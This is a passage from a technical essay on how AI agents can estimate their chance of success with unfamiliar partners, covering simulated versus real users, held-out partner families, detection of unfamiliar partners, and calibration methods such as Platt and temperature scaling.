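The index can mislead someone testing forecasts, because a simulator can sound unlike a person and still make the tasks about as hard as people do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on the index, but its ECE of 8.1 points was the same as that between groups of people. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 but had a higher ECE, 17.2 points. The ECE between groups of people is a useful baseline, because even two groups of real people won't produce identical success rates. Seshadri and colleagues' ECE of 15.1 has no such baseline.

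Testing with real people also shows whether they agree with the benchmark about what counts as success. Participants said that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench marked as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. A forecast of the benchmark's result may therefore be a poor guide to whether the customer will be satisfied.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

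Seshadri and colleagues report that simulated customers make the agent look worse than it is on the hardest tasks, while Zhou and colleagues report that simulated customers mostly make it look better overall. Much of this difference comes from how Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty.

Its hardest tasks were those the agent had failed five times out of five with simulated customers. Selecting tasks this way fixed their simulated success rate at zero, so any success with a real person would count as underestimation. Some of those failures were probably bad luck. A task with a true simulated success rate of 30.8%, the rate with real people, would produce five failures in a row about 16% of the time. The easiest tasks have the opposite bias, because a simulated rate of 100% can only be too high. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by defining difficulty as the average success rate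 over all 31 simulators.

The studies agree more closely without the hardest tasks. The success rate with simulated customers averages 60% over the other five levels. With real people, it averages 45.2% over all six levels and 30.8% at the hardest, so their average over the other five is (6 × 45.2 − 30.8) / 5, or about 48%. Simulated customers therefore inflate the success rate by about 12 points on these tasks. Choosing equal numbers of tasks at each level also made the inflation look smaller. The simulated success rate was 67.8% on the full set of shop tasks, so very hard tasks are less common there than among the 18.

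Task selection may not explain everything. Real people may sometimes succeed on tasks where GPT-4o, playing the customer, reliably fails. Rerunning the simulated customers on the three hardest tasks would help show whether real people do. The studies also used different agents, and Zhou and colleagues discarded conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had played the customer badly. This may have removed some real confusion and raised the human success rate, in which case their study understates the inflation.

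### What follows for self-assessment

The ECE in both studies compares two success rates, so it measures the simulator's error and not the error in the agent's own forecasts.

The two kinds of error are still connected. At a given level of difficulty, let f be the agent's average forecast, s its success rate with simulated users and h its success rate with real ones. Then

|f − h| ≤ |f − s| + |s − h|.

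The agent's error with real users is at most its error with simulated users plus the simulator's error. If the agent's forecasts match its results with simulated users at every level, and it makes the same forecasts for real users, its average error over the levels will equal the simulator's ECE. For the US participants in the first study, this error would be 15.1 points.

This doesn't necessarily mean that agents are overconfident with real people. An agent might lower its forecast after a terse first message, or it might already be pessimistic enough with simulated users to roughly offset the difference. An agent can also forecast poorly when the simulator is perfect. If it succeeds with 60% of both simulated and real users but forecasts a 90% chance of success with each, the simulator's ECE is zero, but the agent is 30 points too confident.

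### More realistic simulated users

Newer models still don't behave like real users when simply told to act like them. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) finds that real users reveal 56% of what they want in their first message, while GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reveal much more. Both models also repeat themselves more than real users do.

More detailed instructions can increase the ECE. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for humans. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for humans, and the ECE rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues gave simulated customers a name and a city from one of the countries in their study, which reduced the ECE by 7.9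 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya.

Two papers from October 2026 use records of real conversations instead. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, turn a person's behavior in a conversation into a list of numbers, then turn the numbers into written instructions for any language model. To train this system, they had a model compare what real users wrote with what simulators would have written at the same point. The system can imitate a recorded user or generate a new one.

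They tested it on 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. The table shows by how many percentage points the success rate with simulated customers differed from 61%. The middle column uses the personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, which come from a program optimized to produce varied, human-like behaviour.

| Model playing the customer | No persona | Personas from the optimized program | New users generated by CUE |
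|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 45 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 34 | 12 |

CUE helped a lot with Gemini, made no real difference with GPT and made Llama worse. With all three models, it came closer to the human success rate than the optimized personas did, but a developer can't assume it will beat a plain prompt. With Gemini, the optimized personas scored highest on one of two measures of natural behaviour, which relies on the features they were optimized for, but they made the success rate less accurate. Kantharuban and Mueller therefore recommend checking outcomes directly instead of inferring them from how human a simulator seems.

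*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains a dedicated simulator with 9 billion parameters. The simulator first learns to predict the next user message in 21.2 million examples, then trains on 2,155 conversations in which users had explained why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for realistic behaviour, including 13 difficult habits such as adding requirements late or judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned.

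MIMESIS had an ECE of 6.9 points on τ-bench, compared with 13.5 for Osim-8B, another purpose-built simulator, and 18.8 for GPT-5.5. The ECE between groups of people was 8.1, so by this measure MIMESIS is as close to people as they are to one another. A smaller version with 4 billion parameters did much worse, at 13.7.

The match is open to doubt because the simulated conversations may have involved a newer agent than the real ones. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with real people 63.6% of the time, exactly the rate that Zhou and colleagues found for GPT-5.2. The ECE between groups of people is also the same in both papers, so the human conversations are probably the same ones. If so, GPT-5.5 would probably do better with real people than the reported rate, which would mean that MIMESIS makes the tasks harder than people do and that the simulators that seemed too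 easy are closer to people than they look. Running the same agent with new participants would settle this.

### Training with better simulated users

A more realistic simulator could also produce an agent that copes better with unfamiliar users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of a small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. One copy practised with a language model told to play a user, and another with the same model after further training on messages real users had written to chatbots. The table shows how AI judges scored the two assistants out of 100.

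| Simulated user in the test | Assistant trained with the role-playing model | Assistant trained with the model of real users |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Model of real users | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| A second model of real users, new to both | 73.0 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the role-playing model would have seen almost no difference between the assistants. The second model of real users, trained on conversations from a later period with other chatbots, showed a difference of almost ten points. This model is more familiar to the right-hand assistant, whose training partner came from the same method and collection project. But that assistant also did slightly better with the role-playing model, which it had not been trained with.

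The result also held with people. In a study, 283 participants compared the assistants' answers on writing tasks. The assistant trained with the model of real users won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, while the one trained with the role-playing model won 50.6%, which is no better than chance.

Phan and colleagues found a similar benefit for agents that use tools and carry out tasks. They trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS, then tested both with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with the other agent's 26.1. They did not test these agents with people.

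*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reports that training with its personas raised task success with real people by 23%. The same personas gave very inaccurate success rates in Kantharuban and Mueller's test. Simulated customers who are more difficult than real ones may be good for training an agent but bad for calibrating its forecast of its own success, so developers should choose partners for training and calibration separately.

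None of these studies recorded the agents' forecasts. If training raises the customer-service agent's success with real customers from 60% to 70% while it still forecasts 90%, its forecast error falls from 30 points to 20, even though it has learned nothing about its own limits.

### Holding out whole families of partners

A family is a group of partners whose behaviour has a common source, such as the same underlying model, prompt, script or training data. If a developer splits conversations at random, every family ends up on both sides of the split, so the test checks only whether the forecast is right for kinds of partner the developer already has. To estimate the error with a new kind, the developer must keep a whole family out of both training and calibration.

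1. **Trace where each partner's behaviour comes from.** GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 should count as one family even though they are different models. For people, record how they were recruited and which groups they belong to.

2. **Separate partners that share only one source.** Suppose the partners are four models, each with three styles of prompt, making 12 in all. To test a new model with a new style, hold out one of each. The test partner is the one that combines them. Calibrate with the six partners that have neither, and leave out the other five, which share either the model or the style with the test partner.

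3. **Hold out some requests as well.** Calibrate with familiar partners on one set of requests, then use a second set to test both familiar and held-out partners. If the forecast is wrong only with the held-out family, the partners are responsible. If it is wrong with both, the new requests may be.

4. **Fix everything before the test.** This includes the agent, the question that asks for its forecast and any correction to the answer. If the result leads the developer to change one of these, the family is no longer unfamiliar and the next test needs another.

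5. **Hold out each family in turn.** Recalibrate each time with the families that remain, and report each error separately.

Suppose an agent succeeds at the rates below. It knows nothing about its partner, so it forecasts its average success rate with the three families used for calibration.

| Family held out | Success rate | Forecast | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | 90% | 77% | −13 |
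| Other models | 88% | 78% | −10 |
| Scripted partners | 84% | 79% | −5 |
| Real people | 60% | 87% | +27 |

With a random split, the forecast and the actual success rate would both have been about 80%, and the average error would have been zero. The four errors in the table also average zero, apart from rounding. This always happens when the forecast is a plain average of the other families, because each family's success rate enters its own error once and the other three errors at one third each with the opposite sign, so the contributions cancel. The average error is useless as a summary for this reason. The last row matters most for an agent that will serve the public.

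When the partners are real people, the developer should split the conversations by person, since two conversations with the same customer are likely to be alike, and should hold out whole groups where possible, such as older customers or speakers of one dialect. People whose conversations helped build a simulator can't also serve as an independent test of it. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then giving people a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every domain. That set still has to be large enough to detect an error of the size that matters.

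The procedure can also make an agent's forecasts look more reliable than they are if the families are too alike. An agent calibrated with four polite, forthcoming simulators will probably forecast well for a fifth of the same kind. Before relying on a small forecast error, the developer should compare the families' behaviour on simple measures, such as the share of very short messages and how much each partner reveals at the start. If the held-out family falls within the range of the others on every measure, the test has not included an unfamiliar partner.

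## Detecting a partner the agent does not understand

However carefully a developer chooses test partners, an agent will later meet some people and agents that behave like none of them. It can look for this by comparing a partner's behaviour with what it expected. If it notices a mismatch, it can at least stop trusting its usual forecast.

### Choosing among known types

Many methods for ad hoc teamwork give the agent a list of partner types, each with a policy that lets the agent calculate how likely that type was to take a given action. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) points out that the designers have to supply both the list and the policies.

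The agent starts with a probability for each type of partner and updates it with Bayes' rule after every action. It multiplies each type's probability by the chance that such a partner would have acted this way, then rescales the results to sum to one. *Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method, PLASTIC, in which the agent then follows the strategy it has prepared for the most likely type. The paper's own method blends the prepared strategies in proportion to the probabilities, and it works even if the agent can't see its teammates' actions. It still assumes that the team and its task are one of a known number of combinations. In *ReCollab* (2025), a language model compares a teammate's behaviour with a written rubric to name its type, but it also has to choose from a finite list.

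Dividing by the total causes the trouble. Suppose a partner repeatedly plays left or right. Type A plays left 80% of the time and type B 20%. The agent considers them equally likely at first, then sees its partner play left 12 times in 20. Each left multiplies the odds on type A by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each right divides them by 4. The odds end at 4^(12 − 8), or 256 to 1, so the agent is 99.6% sure that its partner is type A.

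But a type A partner plays left 16 times in 20 on average. This partner fits type A poorly and type B far worse, and the probabilities only compare the two types. More evidence makes the mistake worse, because if the partner keeps this up and plays left 60 times in 100, the odds in favor of type A rise to more than a trillion to one.

The error carries over to the agent's forecast of its own success. Suppose the agent succeeds with 90% of type A partners and 80% of type B partners. Its forecast is an average of these two rates, weighted by the probability of each type, so it always lies between 80% and 90%. If the agent's true chance of success with this partner is 60%, the forecast cannot fall that low, whatever the partner does.

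One remedy is to add a "neither" model, which plays left or right at random. The table shows the result if the agent starts with probabilities of 45% for type A, 45% for type B and 10% for neither.

| Model | Chance of this exact sequence | Probability with only A and B | Probability with "neither" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1.8 in 10 million | 99.6% | 45.3% |
| Type B | 0.007 in 10 million | 0.4% | 0.2% |
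| Neither | 9.5 in 10 million | – | 54.5% |

The agent now assigns a probability slightly above 50% to not knowing this partner. That figure depends heavily on the starting probability, and would be only about 10% if "neither" had started at 1%. The starting probability matters less as evidence builds up. After 60 lefts in 100, "neither" has a probability of at least 99% with both starting values.

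Random play is also a crude model of the partners the designers left out. A partner who strictly alternates between left and right would raise the agent's probability for "neither" to about 91% after 20 actions. The agent would be right that the partner is neither type, but it would treat a perfectly predictable partner as unpredictable.

### Testing whether a type fits at all

Another remedy is to check separately whether each type could have produced this behaviour. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, recommends this as an alternative because Bayesian probabilities measure how likely the models are relative to one another, not whether any of them is correct. The agent can seldom rule a type out completely. As *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) notes, a model that allows every action the partner took remains possible, however badly it fits. A type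 A partner could play left only 12 times in 20, so the agent has to decide how unlikely the behaviour must be before it rejects the type.

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019) gives a general procedure. The agent takes the situations its partner has faced and simulates what a partner of the supposed type would have done in each. It scores the difference between the real and simulated actions, then checks how often two simulated sets differ by at least as much:

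p = P(|T(ã, â)| ≥ |T(a, â)|)

Here a is the list of real actions, â and ã are two simulated lists, and T is the score. A small p means that a partner truly of this type would rarely act so differently from the simulation.

In the left/right game, the agent can count left plays instead of running simulations. In 20 actions, a type A partner plays left 12 times or fewer about 3.2% of the time, and a type B partner plays left 12 times or more about once in 10,000. An agent that sees 12 left plays and rejects any type with a probability below 5% would therefore reject both, without needing a "neither" model or a starting probability for one. It would also wrongly reject up to one familiar partner in 20, and more if it repeats the test after every action.

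The result also depends on which score the agent uses. A partner who plays left 16 times and then right four times matches type A's average exactly, so counting the moves reveals no difference. A score based on the longest run of rights would make the four rights at the end stand out. For this reason, *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* lets the agent combine several scores in one test.

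### Noticing a switch

A partner the agent understands may later change its behavior. Ordinary Bayesian updating is slow to detect this change because it gives old evidence as much weight as new. If a partner behaves like type A for 100 actions and then switches to type B, the agent needs about 100 more actions just to return to even odds between the two types.

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) covers DriftER, an early method that uses prediction errors instead. The agent learns a model of an opponent and tracks how often its predictions are wrong. A sustained rise in errors indicates that the opponent has switched strategies, and DriftER detects such switches with high probability. But the opponent has to keep the same strategy long enough for the agent to learn the model.

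Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, avoid that wait by giving the agent a bank of policies in advance. For each policy, the agent keeps a running error, which it updates after every action:

new running error = old running error + (1 − p) − d

Here p is the probability that the policy gave to the action the partner took, so surprising actions add more. The term d, called the decay, stops the error from growing merely because the partner acts with some randomness. It is a weighted average of two expected errors:

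d = α × (error if the partner follows the policy) + (1 − α) × (error if it doesn't)

The running error can't fall below zero. If the error for the policy the agent currently assumes reaches a threshold, the agent concludes that the partner has switched and picks the policy with the lowest running error.

For type A, a left action has an error of 0.2 and a right action 0.8. The average error is 0.32 if the partner is type A, and the method assumes 0.5 otherwise. With α at 0.9, d is 0.338, so a left action lowers the running error by 0.138 and a right action raises it by 0.462. With a type A partner, the running error falls by an average of 0.018 per action. After a switch to type B, it rises by an average of 0.342 per action and would reach a threshold of 3 in about nine actions. With the partner who plays left 60% of the time, it rises by an average of 0.102 per action and would take about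 29 actions to reach the threshold.

The method can fail to detect that a partner has become more rigid. A partner who always plays left has an error of 0.2 every time, which is less than a true type A partner's average, so the running error stays at zero. Missing this change could matter a great deal if the task sometimes requires the partner to play right.

Mridul and colleagues tested their method on a grid where two predators have to catch two prey within 40 steps. The agent controls one predator and must work out which prey to chase, because the other predator switches its target every 100 steps. The paper calls this other predator an opponent, though the two work together. The agent earned an average reward of 90.0, compared with 60.1 for an agent trained by a standard method with the same switching partner. Its rewards also had a lower standard deviation (18.8 compared with 53.0) because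 it failed to catch both prey less often.

This is good evidence that switch detection helps when the partner moves between two behaviours that the agent already knows. Mridul and colleagues leave unforeseen behaviours to future work. Faced with one, their agent would still pick the least bad policy in its bank, reach the threshold again, and pick another. A developer could treat repeated switches in quick succession as an alarm, since they suggest that no policy in the bank fits.

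### Delay and false alarms

In the experiments, a higher α made the running error rise faster after a switch, and the agent's assumption about its partner was correct more of the time. But a higher α also tolerates less ordinary randomness, so it can produce more false alarms. The running error also takes longer to settle after a correct detection.

Every detector faces some version of this trade-off, which is easy to calculate for a simple rule in the left/right game. Under this rule, the agent assumes that its partner is type A and raises an alarm if the partner chooses right too often.

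| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms with a true type A partner | Alarms with a partner who plays left 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more rights in 20 actions | 8.7% | 75% |
| 8 or more rights in 20 actions | 3.2% | 58% |
| 10 or more rights in 20 actions | 0.3% | 24% |
| 16 or more rights in 50 actions | 3.1% | 90% |

After 20 actions, the agent can have few false alarms or catch most unfamiliar partners, but not both. Waiting for 50 actions raises detection from 58% to 90% at about the same rate of false alarms. The agent may not be able to wait, though, if the task lasts only 20 actions or the partner's behaviour causes harm before the 50th.

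The customer-service agent is in this position. Most of its conversations with real customers look just like the test, and the rest fail at the first unexpected reply, so a detector that starts over with each customer can't help.

Checking replies across several customers works much better. The test customers never broke the convention, so a single unexpected reply shows that the real customers are different. An agent, or a developer with access to its records, has a 70% chance of seeing at least one such reply within three conversations and a 98% chance within ten. This is too late to help with the first few customers, but the agent or developer can still correct the forecast for the next thousand.

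### Rationality as a measure of fit

Robots that work near people often predict movement by assuming that a person is roughly rational, meaning that they usually choose actions that serve their goal. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use a standard formula for this, the Boltzmann model:

P(action) = exp(β × Q(action)) / sum of exp(β × Q) over all possible actions

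Q measures how well an action serves the person's supposed goal. For someone walking to a door, Q is highest for a step straight towards it. The coefficient β traditionally measures how rational the person is. When β is zero, the person chooses actions at random, and as β increases, they choose the best action more reliably.

Fisac and colleagues instead treat β as a measure of how well the robot's model fits the person. Someone who steps around spilled coffee is behaving sensibly, but looks irrational to a robot that can't detect the spill. A low β then means that the robot's model of the person's goal doesn't explain what the person is doing, whatever the reason.

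The robot estimates β by applying Bayes' rule to about ten possible values. After each step the person takes, it multiplies each value's probability by the chance of that step under that value, then rescales the results to sum to one. Between steps, it evens out the probabilities slightly, so old observations gradually lose their influence and its estimate of β can recover.

In the left/right game, suppose the partner's goal gives left a Q of 1 and right a Q of 0. Type A, which plays left 80% of the time, then has a β of 1.39, a partner who plays left 60% of the time has a β of 0.41, and the "neither" model has a β of 0. If the agent considers these three values equally likely at first, then after 12 lefts in 20 actions their probabilities are 7%, 56% and 37%, respectively. The agent now gives left a probability of about 58% for the next action, whereas the agent that knew only types A and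 B would still give it 80%.

When β falls, the robot considers many places where the person might be in a few seconds, rather than only a narrow path to the door. It still accepts only paths with an estimated collision risk below 1%, so it keeps further away from the person.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone crossed the room. They compared a drone that estimated β with two whose confidence in their model was fixed, one high and one low. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people stepped around a spill that was not in the drone's model, the drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer. The drone that estimated β also reached its destination sooner.

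The people in the recordings couldn't react to the drone, and the model assumes they wouldn't. A partner in a conversation responds to the agent, so a drop in β could come from the agent's own last message. The basic idea should still apply to conversation, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### When the wrong explanation fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to a robot arm that has to learn what a person wants. The person guides the arm as it carries a cup of coffee to a table. The robot considers different mixtures of three aims: moving efficiently, staying close to the table, and keeping away from a laptop.

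For each mixture, the robot also estimates β, which Bobu and colleagues call its situational confidence. If the most likely β is below a set level for every mixture, the robot flags a problem and might then ask for clarification or disregard the guidance. Low situational confidence differs from uncertainty about which aim is right. When the table and the laptop both explain the movement well, the robot can be unsure between them but still have high situational confidence.

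Twelve people guided the robot's arm. When they tried to protect the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the correct aim in ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, which was not among the robot's aims, its confidence was low for every mixture.

Then the researchers changed the starting position. People were still protecting themselves, but some of the paths that protected them also happened to avoid the laptop. For those paths, the robot was highly confident that the person cared about the laptop. This explanation was wrong, but it fit the robot's observations.

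Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation and expect it to get worse as robots consider more possible aims, because a robot with more explanations to choose from is more likely to find one that fits by accident. They suggest using more varied input, since a wrong explanation is unlikely to fit all of it. In their experiment, combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence because several people had ignored the laptop when choosing their paths.

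The opposite error also occurred: with only one demonstration, a robot may fail to understand someone whose aim is already on its list. Staying close to the table was one of the listed aims, and the best way to do it was to lower the cup at once. Most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy and gave no clear answer, but all 12 together pointed to the right aim.

A language model can generate far more explanations of its partner's behavior than a robot with three aims. If a customer ignores a question, the model might explain it by saying the customer is busy, confused or annoyed, and each explanation could fit a single message. I would therefore put little weight on a model's claim to understand its partner unless its explanation also predicts what the partner does next.

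### Recognizing another language model

If language models could tell which model they were talking to, they might be able to adjust their forecasts. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, call this ability interlocutor awareness. They showed models a single response, such as a mathematical solution, a summary or an opinion on a moral question, and asked which family of models had written it. They tested nine models from five families.

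Models were best at recognizing their own family, and many did so more than 90% of the time. They were moderately good at recognizing GPT models and mostly poor at recognizing others. Models with stronger reasoning did slightly better on families other than their own.

Much of the models' apparent success at recognizing their own family could come from a tendency to name that family. On mathematical problems, GPT models recognized their own family with an F1 score of 0.37. F1 combines the share of GPT texts that a model identifies with the share of its "GPT" answers that are correct. If a fifth of the texts came from GPT, a model that answered "GPT" every time would identify all of them and have an F1 of 0.33.

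Accuracy was 33.8% when the model that wrote the response came out before the identifying model's training data ended. It was 14.9% when the model came out afterwards, which is below the 20% expected from guessing among five families. Choi and colleagues explain that a model learns what other models sound like from their text in its training data, which can't include text from later models. The models in the study are now old, but newer ones have the same problem with every model released after them. They could look up a new model online, but only if they already know its name.

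Knowing the partner's name is also of limited help. In another test, one model explained a math problem to a second model, which then had to solve it. Telling the first model the solver's name raised the accuracy of weak solvers by up to 10% but made almost no difference to strong ones.

The identification test has the same flaw as the choice between types A and B. It asks the model to pick the correct family from a list, so it only measures whether the model can tell which known family fits best. A more useful test of self-assessment would include "none of these" as an option and use responses from models released after the training data ended.

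### Describing a partner by its traits

An agent may not need to know who its partner is if it can describe how the partner behaves. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues have an agent rate each partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits after every interaction. Four traits concern warmth, such as whether the partner is trustworthy, and four concern competence, such as whether it carries out its actions successfully. The agent gives evidence for each rating and sees the latest ratings when it next acts.

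The researchers first tried this in two simple games, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, each played for 50 rounds with a scripted partner. In the Stag Hunt, an agent can hunt a hare for a certain 2 points, or a stag for 5 points if the partner also hunts the stag and succeeds. Without trait ratings, the agent earned 65% less than the best possible strategy. With them, it earned 15% less, which reduced the shortfall by 77%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ratings reduced the shortfall by 42%.

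On more complex tasks, including programming, bargaining and writing research proposals in groups, Abdurahman and colleagues report gains of 3–29% in performance and 6–42% in coordination. These ranges leave out some losses. In bargaining, for example, the coordination score of agents based on GPT-4o-mini fell from 77.5 to about 70.

The gains depended on the quality of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini tended to give everyone similar, favourable ratings, while Qwen3-8B used more of the scale. In Werewolf, a game in which players must find hidden enemies, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 25.3 to 29.5 with its own ratings and to 36.5 with Qwen3-8B's. Both are small models, so the gains may differ in size for current models.

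Ratings can also go out of date. In a separate test, the scripted partner's traits changed abruptly halfway through the game. In the Stag Hunt, agents with ratings were worse than agents without them at recognizing the partner's new level of competence, and slower to return to good choices. The instructions tell agents to look for stable patterns, which helps when a partner is merely inconsistent but delays the response to a real change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with ratings still recognized the new traits better than agents without them, though less well than when the traits stayed the same.

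The Stag Hunt shows how an agent could use trait ratings to forecast its success, though no one asked these agents to do so. If the partner chooses the stag 85% of the time and succeeds in 85% of its attempts, a joint hunt has a 72% chance of success. Hunting the stag becomes worthwhile at 40%.

Ratings of warmth and competence also don't measure whether partners share conventions. The two agents in the maze who read coordinates in opposite orders were both willing and able to help, so they could have given each other the highest ratings while heading for different squares.

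### Novelty that lowers success

An unfamiliar partner is a problem for the forecast only if the partner's differences change the agent's chance of success. In the third part of Fisac and colleagues' experiment, people walked to two goals included in the drone's model and then to one that wasn't. On the last stretch, their movements no longer fitted the model, but all three drones kept about the same distance from them, so even the drone whose confidence in its model stayed high was no less safe. The drone that estimated β did finish several seconds sooner.

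A detector can therefore be excellent at spotting unfamiliar partners and still lead to inaccurate forecasts. Suppose the customer-service agent succeeds with 90% of 200 familiar customers. It then meets 200 new customers, succeeding with 90% of the 100 who write in capital letters and 40% of the 100 who withhold facts. If a detector flags all the new customers and the agent lowers its forecast for them to their average of 65%, the forecast will be 25 points too low for those who write in capitals and 25 points too high for those who withhold facts.

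We can measure the difference by calculating AUROC twice, once for how well the flag picks out unfamiliar customers and once for how well it picks out failures.

| The detector flags | AUROC for unfamiliar customers | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone unfamiliar | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Only customers who withhold facts | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The detector that misses half of the unfamiliar customers is more useful for self-assessment. Developers should therefore report both figures and be wary of a paper that reports only the first.

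A developer can estimate whether an unfamiliar partner matters by measuring how well the agent does when its model of the partner is wrong. In the left/right game, this could mean testing it with a partner who plays at random. Suppose the agent succeeds 88% of the time with such a partner, compared with 90% for type A and 80% for type B. After 12 lefts in 20, when it puts a 55% probability on "neither", its forecast should be about 89%, and it can carry on as before. If it succeeds only 30% of the time with a random partner, its forecast should fall to about 57% on the same evidence. Both forecasts are approximate because the real partner doesn't play at random, but the test shows how much the agent depends on understanding its partner.

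A narrower approach is to monitor only the assumptions that the agent's plan relies on, such as that the customer will answer the question just asked. The agent would then not flag a customer just for typing in capital letters. But it still couldn't detect an impatient partner before the agent's first mistake if the partner behaves as expected until then.

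## Correcting the forecast

An agent that notices its partner is unfamiliar still has to revise its forecast. Rescaling is the simplest way to do this, because it uses only the agent's past forecasts and results. A developer who can list what the agent's strategy assumes about its partner can instead lower the forecast when those assumptions fail. The most demanding approach is to train the agent itself to forecast, which takes many attempts with varied partners.

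### Rescaling past forecasts

To rescale forecasts, a developer collects some with their results, fits a curve that turns each forecast into a probability, and applies the curve to every later forecast. In Platt scaling, the curve is

corrected forecast = 1 / (1 + exp(β₀ + β₁ × c))

where c is the agent's forecast. The developer chooses β₀ and β₁ to make the actual results as probable as possible. Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, T, which divides the logarithm of the odds:

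log(corrected odds) = log(c / (1 − c)) / T

Suppose the customer-service agent forecasts 99% for every test conversation and succeeds in 90% of them. The odds should be 9 to 1 rather than 99 to 1, so T is log 99 / log 9, or about 2.1.

A temperature above 1 pulls forecasts towards 50% but never past it. If an agent forecasts 90% and succeeds 30% of the time, no temperature can correct the forecast, though Platt scaling can. This limit probably explains why, in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.686 to 0.436 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. An agent that succeeded 10% of the time and always forecast 50% would have a similar ECE, 0.4.

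In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich applied Platt scaling to the forecasts of a simulated robot crossing a maze and a real robot arm arranging blocks.

| Task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.916 | 0.911 |
| Blocks | 24.4% | 1.8% | 0.774 | 0.774 |

Correcting the forecast almost eliminates the calibration error but hardly changes the ranking. The researchers fitted and tested the curve on separate parts of one dataset, so the low errors don't show how well it would work under conditions missing from that dataset.

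A new partner is such a condition. The curve records how often the agent succeeded with its old partners after giving each forecast, and it stays correct only if those success rates stay the same. Lowering the customer-service agent's forecast from 99% to 90% therefore still left it 30 points too high for real customers. Rescaling can also make a forecast worse. If the agent had forecast 70% for everyone, the curve would have raised this to 90% to match the test customers, and the error with real customers would have grown from 10 points to 30.

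*Agentic Confidence Calibration* measured this kind of failure when the task changed. Its method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, works like Platt scaling but with up to 48 inputs instead of one. The inputs are calculated from the probabilities the language model assigned to its own words during the attempt. They include how these probabilities changed between steps, how much they varied within a step, and their values at the start and end. The table compares a correction transferred from another benchmark with one fitted on the benchmark itself.

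| Transfer | ECE, transferred | ECE, fitted directly | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, fitted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of factual questions to another | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| Factual questions to graduate-level science | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| Multiple-choice questions to Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

In the last row, the transferred correction ranked the attempts as well as the direct one, even though its probabilities were about 50 points off. In this situation, a developer can keep the ranking and use results from the new setting to adjust only the overall level of the probabilities. If the true success rate is 60%, a developer can usually estimate it to within about 19 points from 25 conversations with new customers, and to within about 10 points from 100.

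A more varied set of examples also helped. A correction fitted on seven benchmarks had an ECE of 0.118 on an eighth, GAIA, which requires planning and tools. Corrections fitted on a single domain had an ECE of about 0.26. A correction fitted on GAIA itself had an ECE of 0.142, although it ranked attempts better. The study varied tasks, models and agent software but not partners, though its results still give developers a reason to fit corrections on several families of partners rather than on one large family.

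### Checking what the strategy assumes

Assumption-alignment tracking starts from the idea that a strategy works only under certain conditions. Cao, Gautam and colleagues, in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, developed it for robots whose software assumes, for example, that the camera is clear and the wheels roll straight. The designer lists these assumptions and writes a small program, called a checker, to score each one from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The corrected forecast is

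Û(x, s) = η(x, s) × U(s)

Here s is the current situation, U(s) is the forecast if every assumption holds, and x is the list of scores. The correction η comes from past attempts and shows how much worse, or occasionally better, the agent does than forecast when the scores are x.

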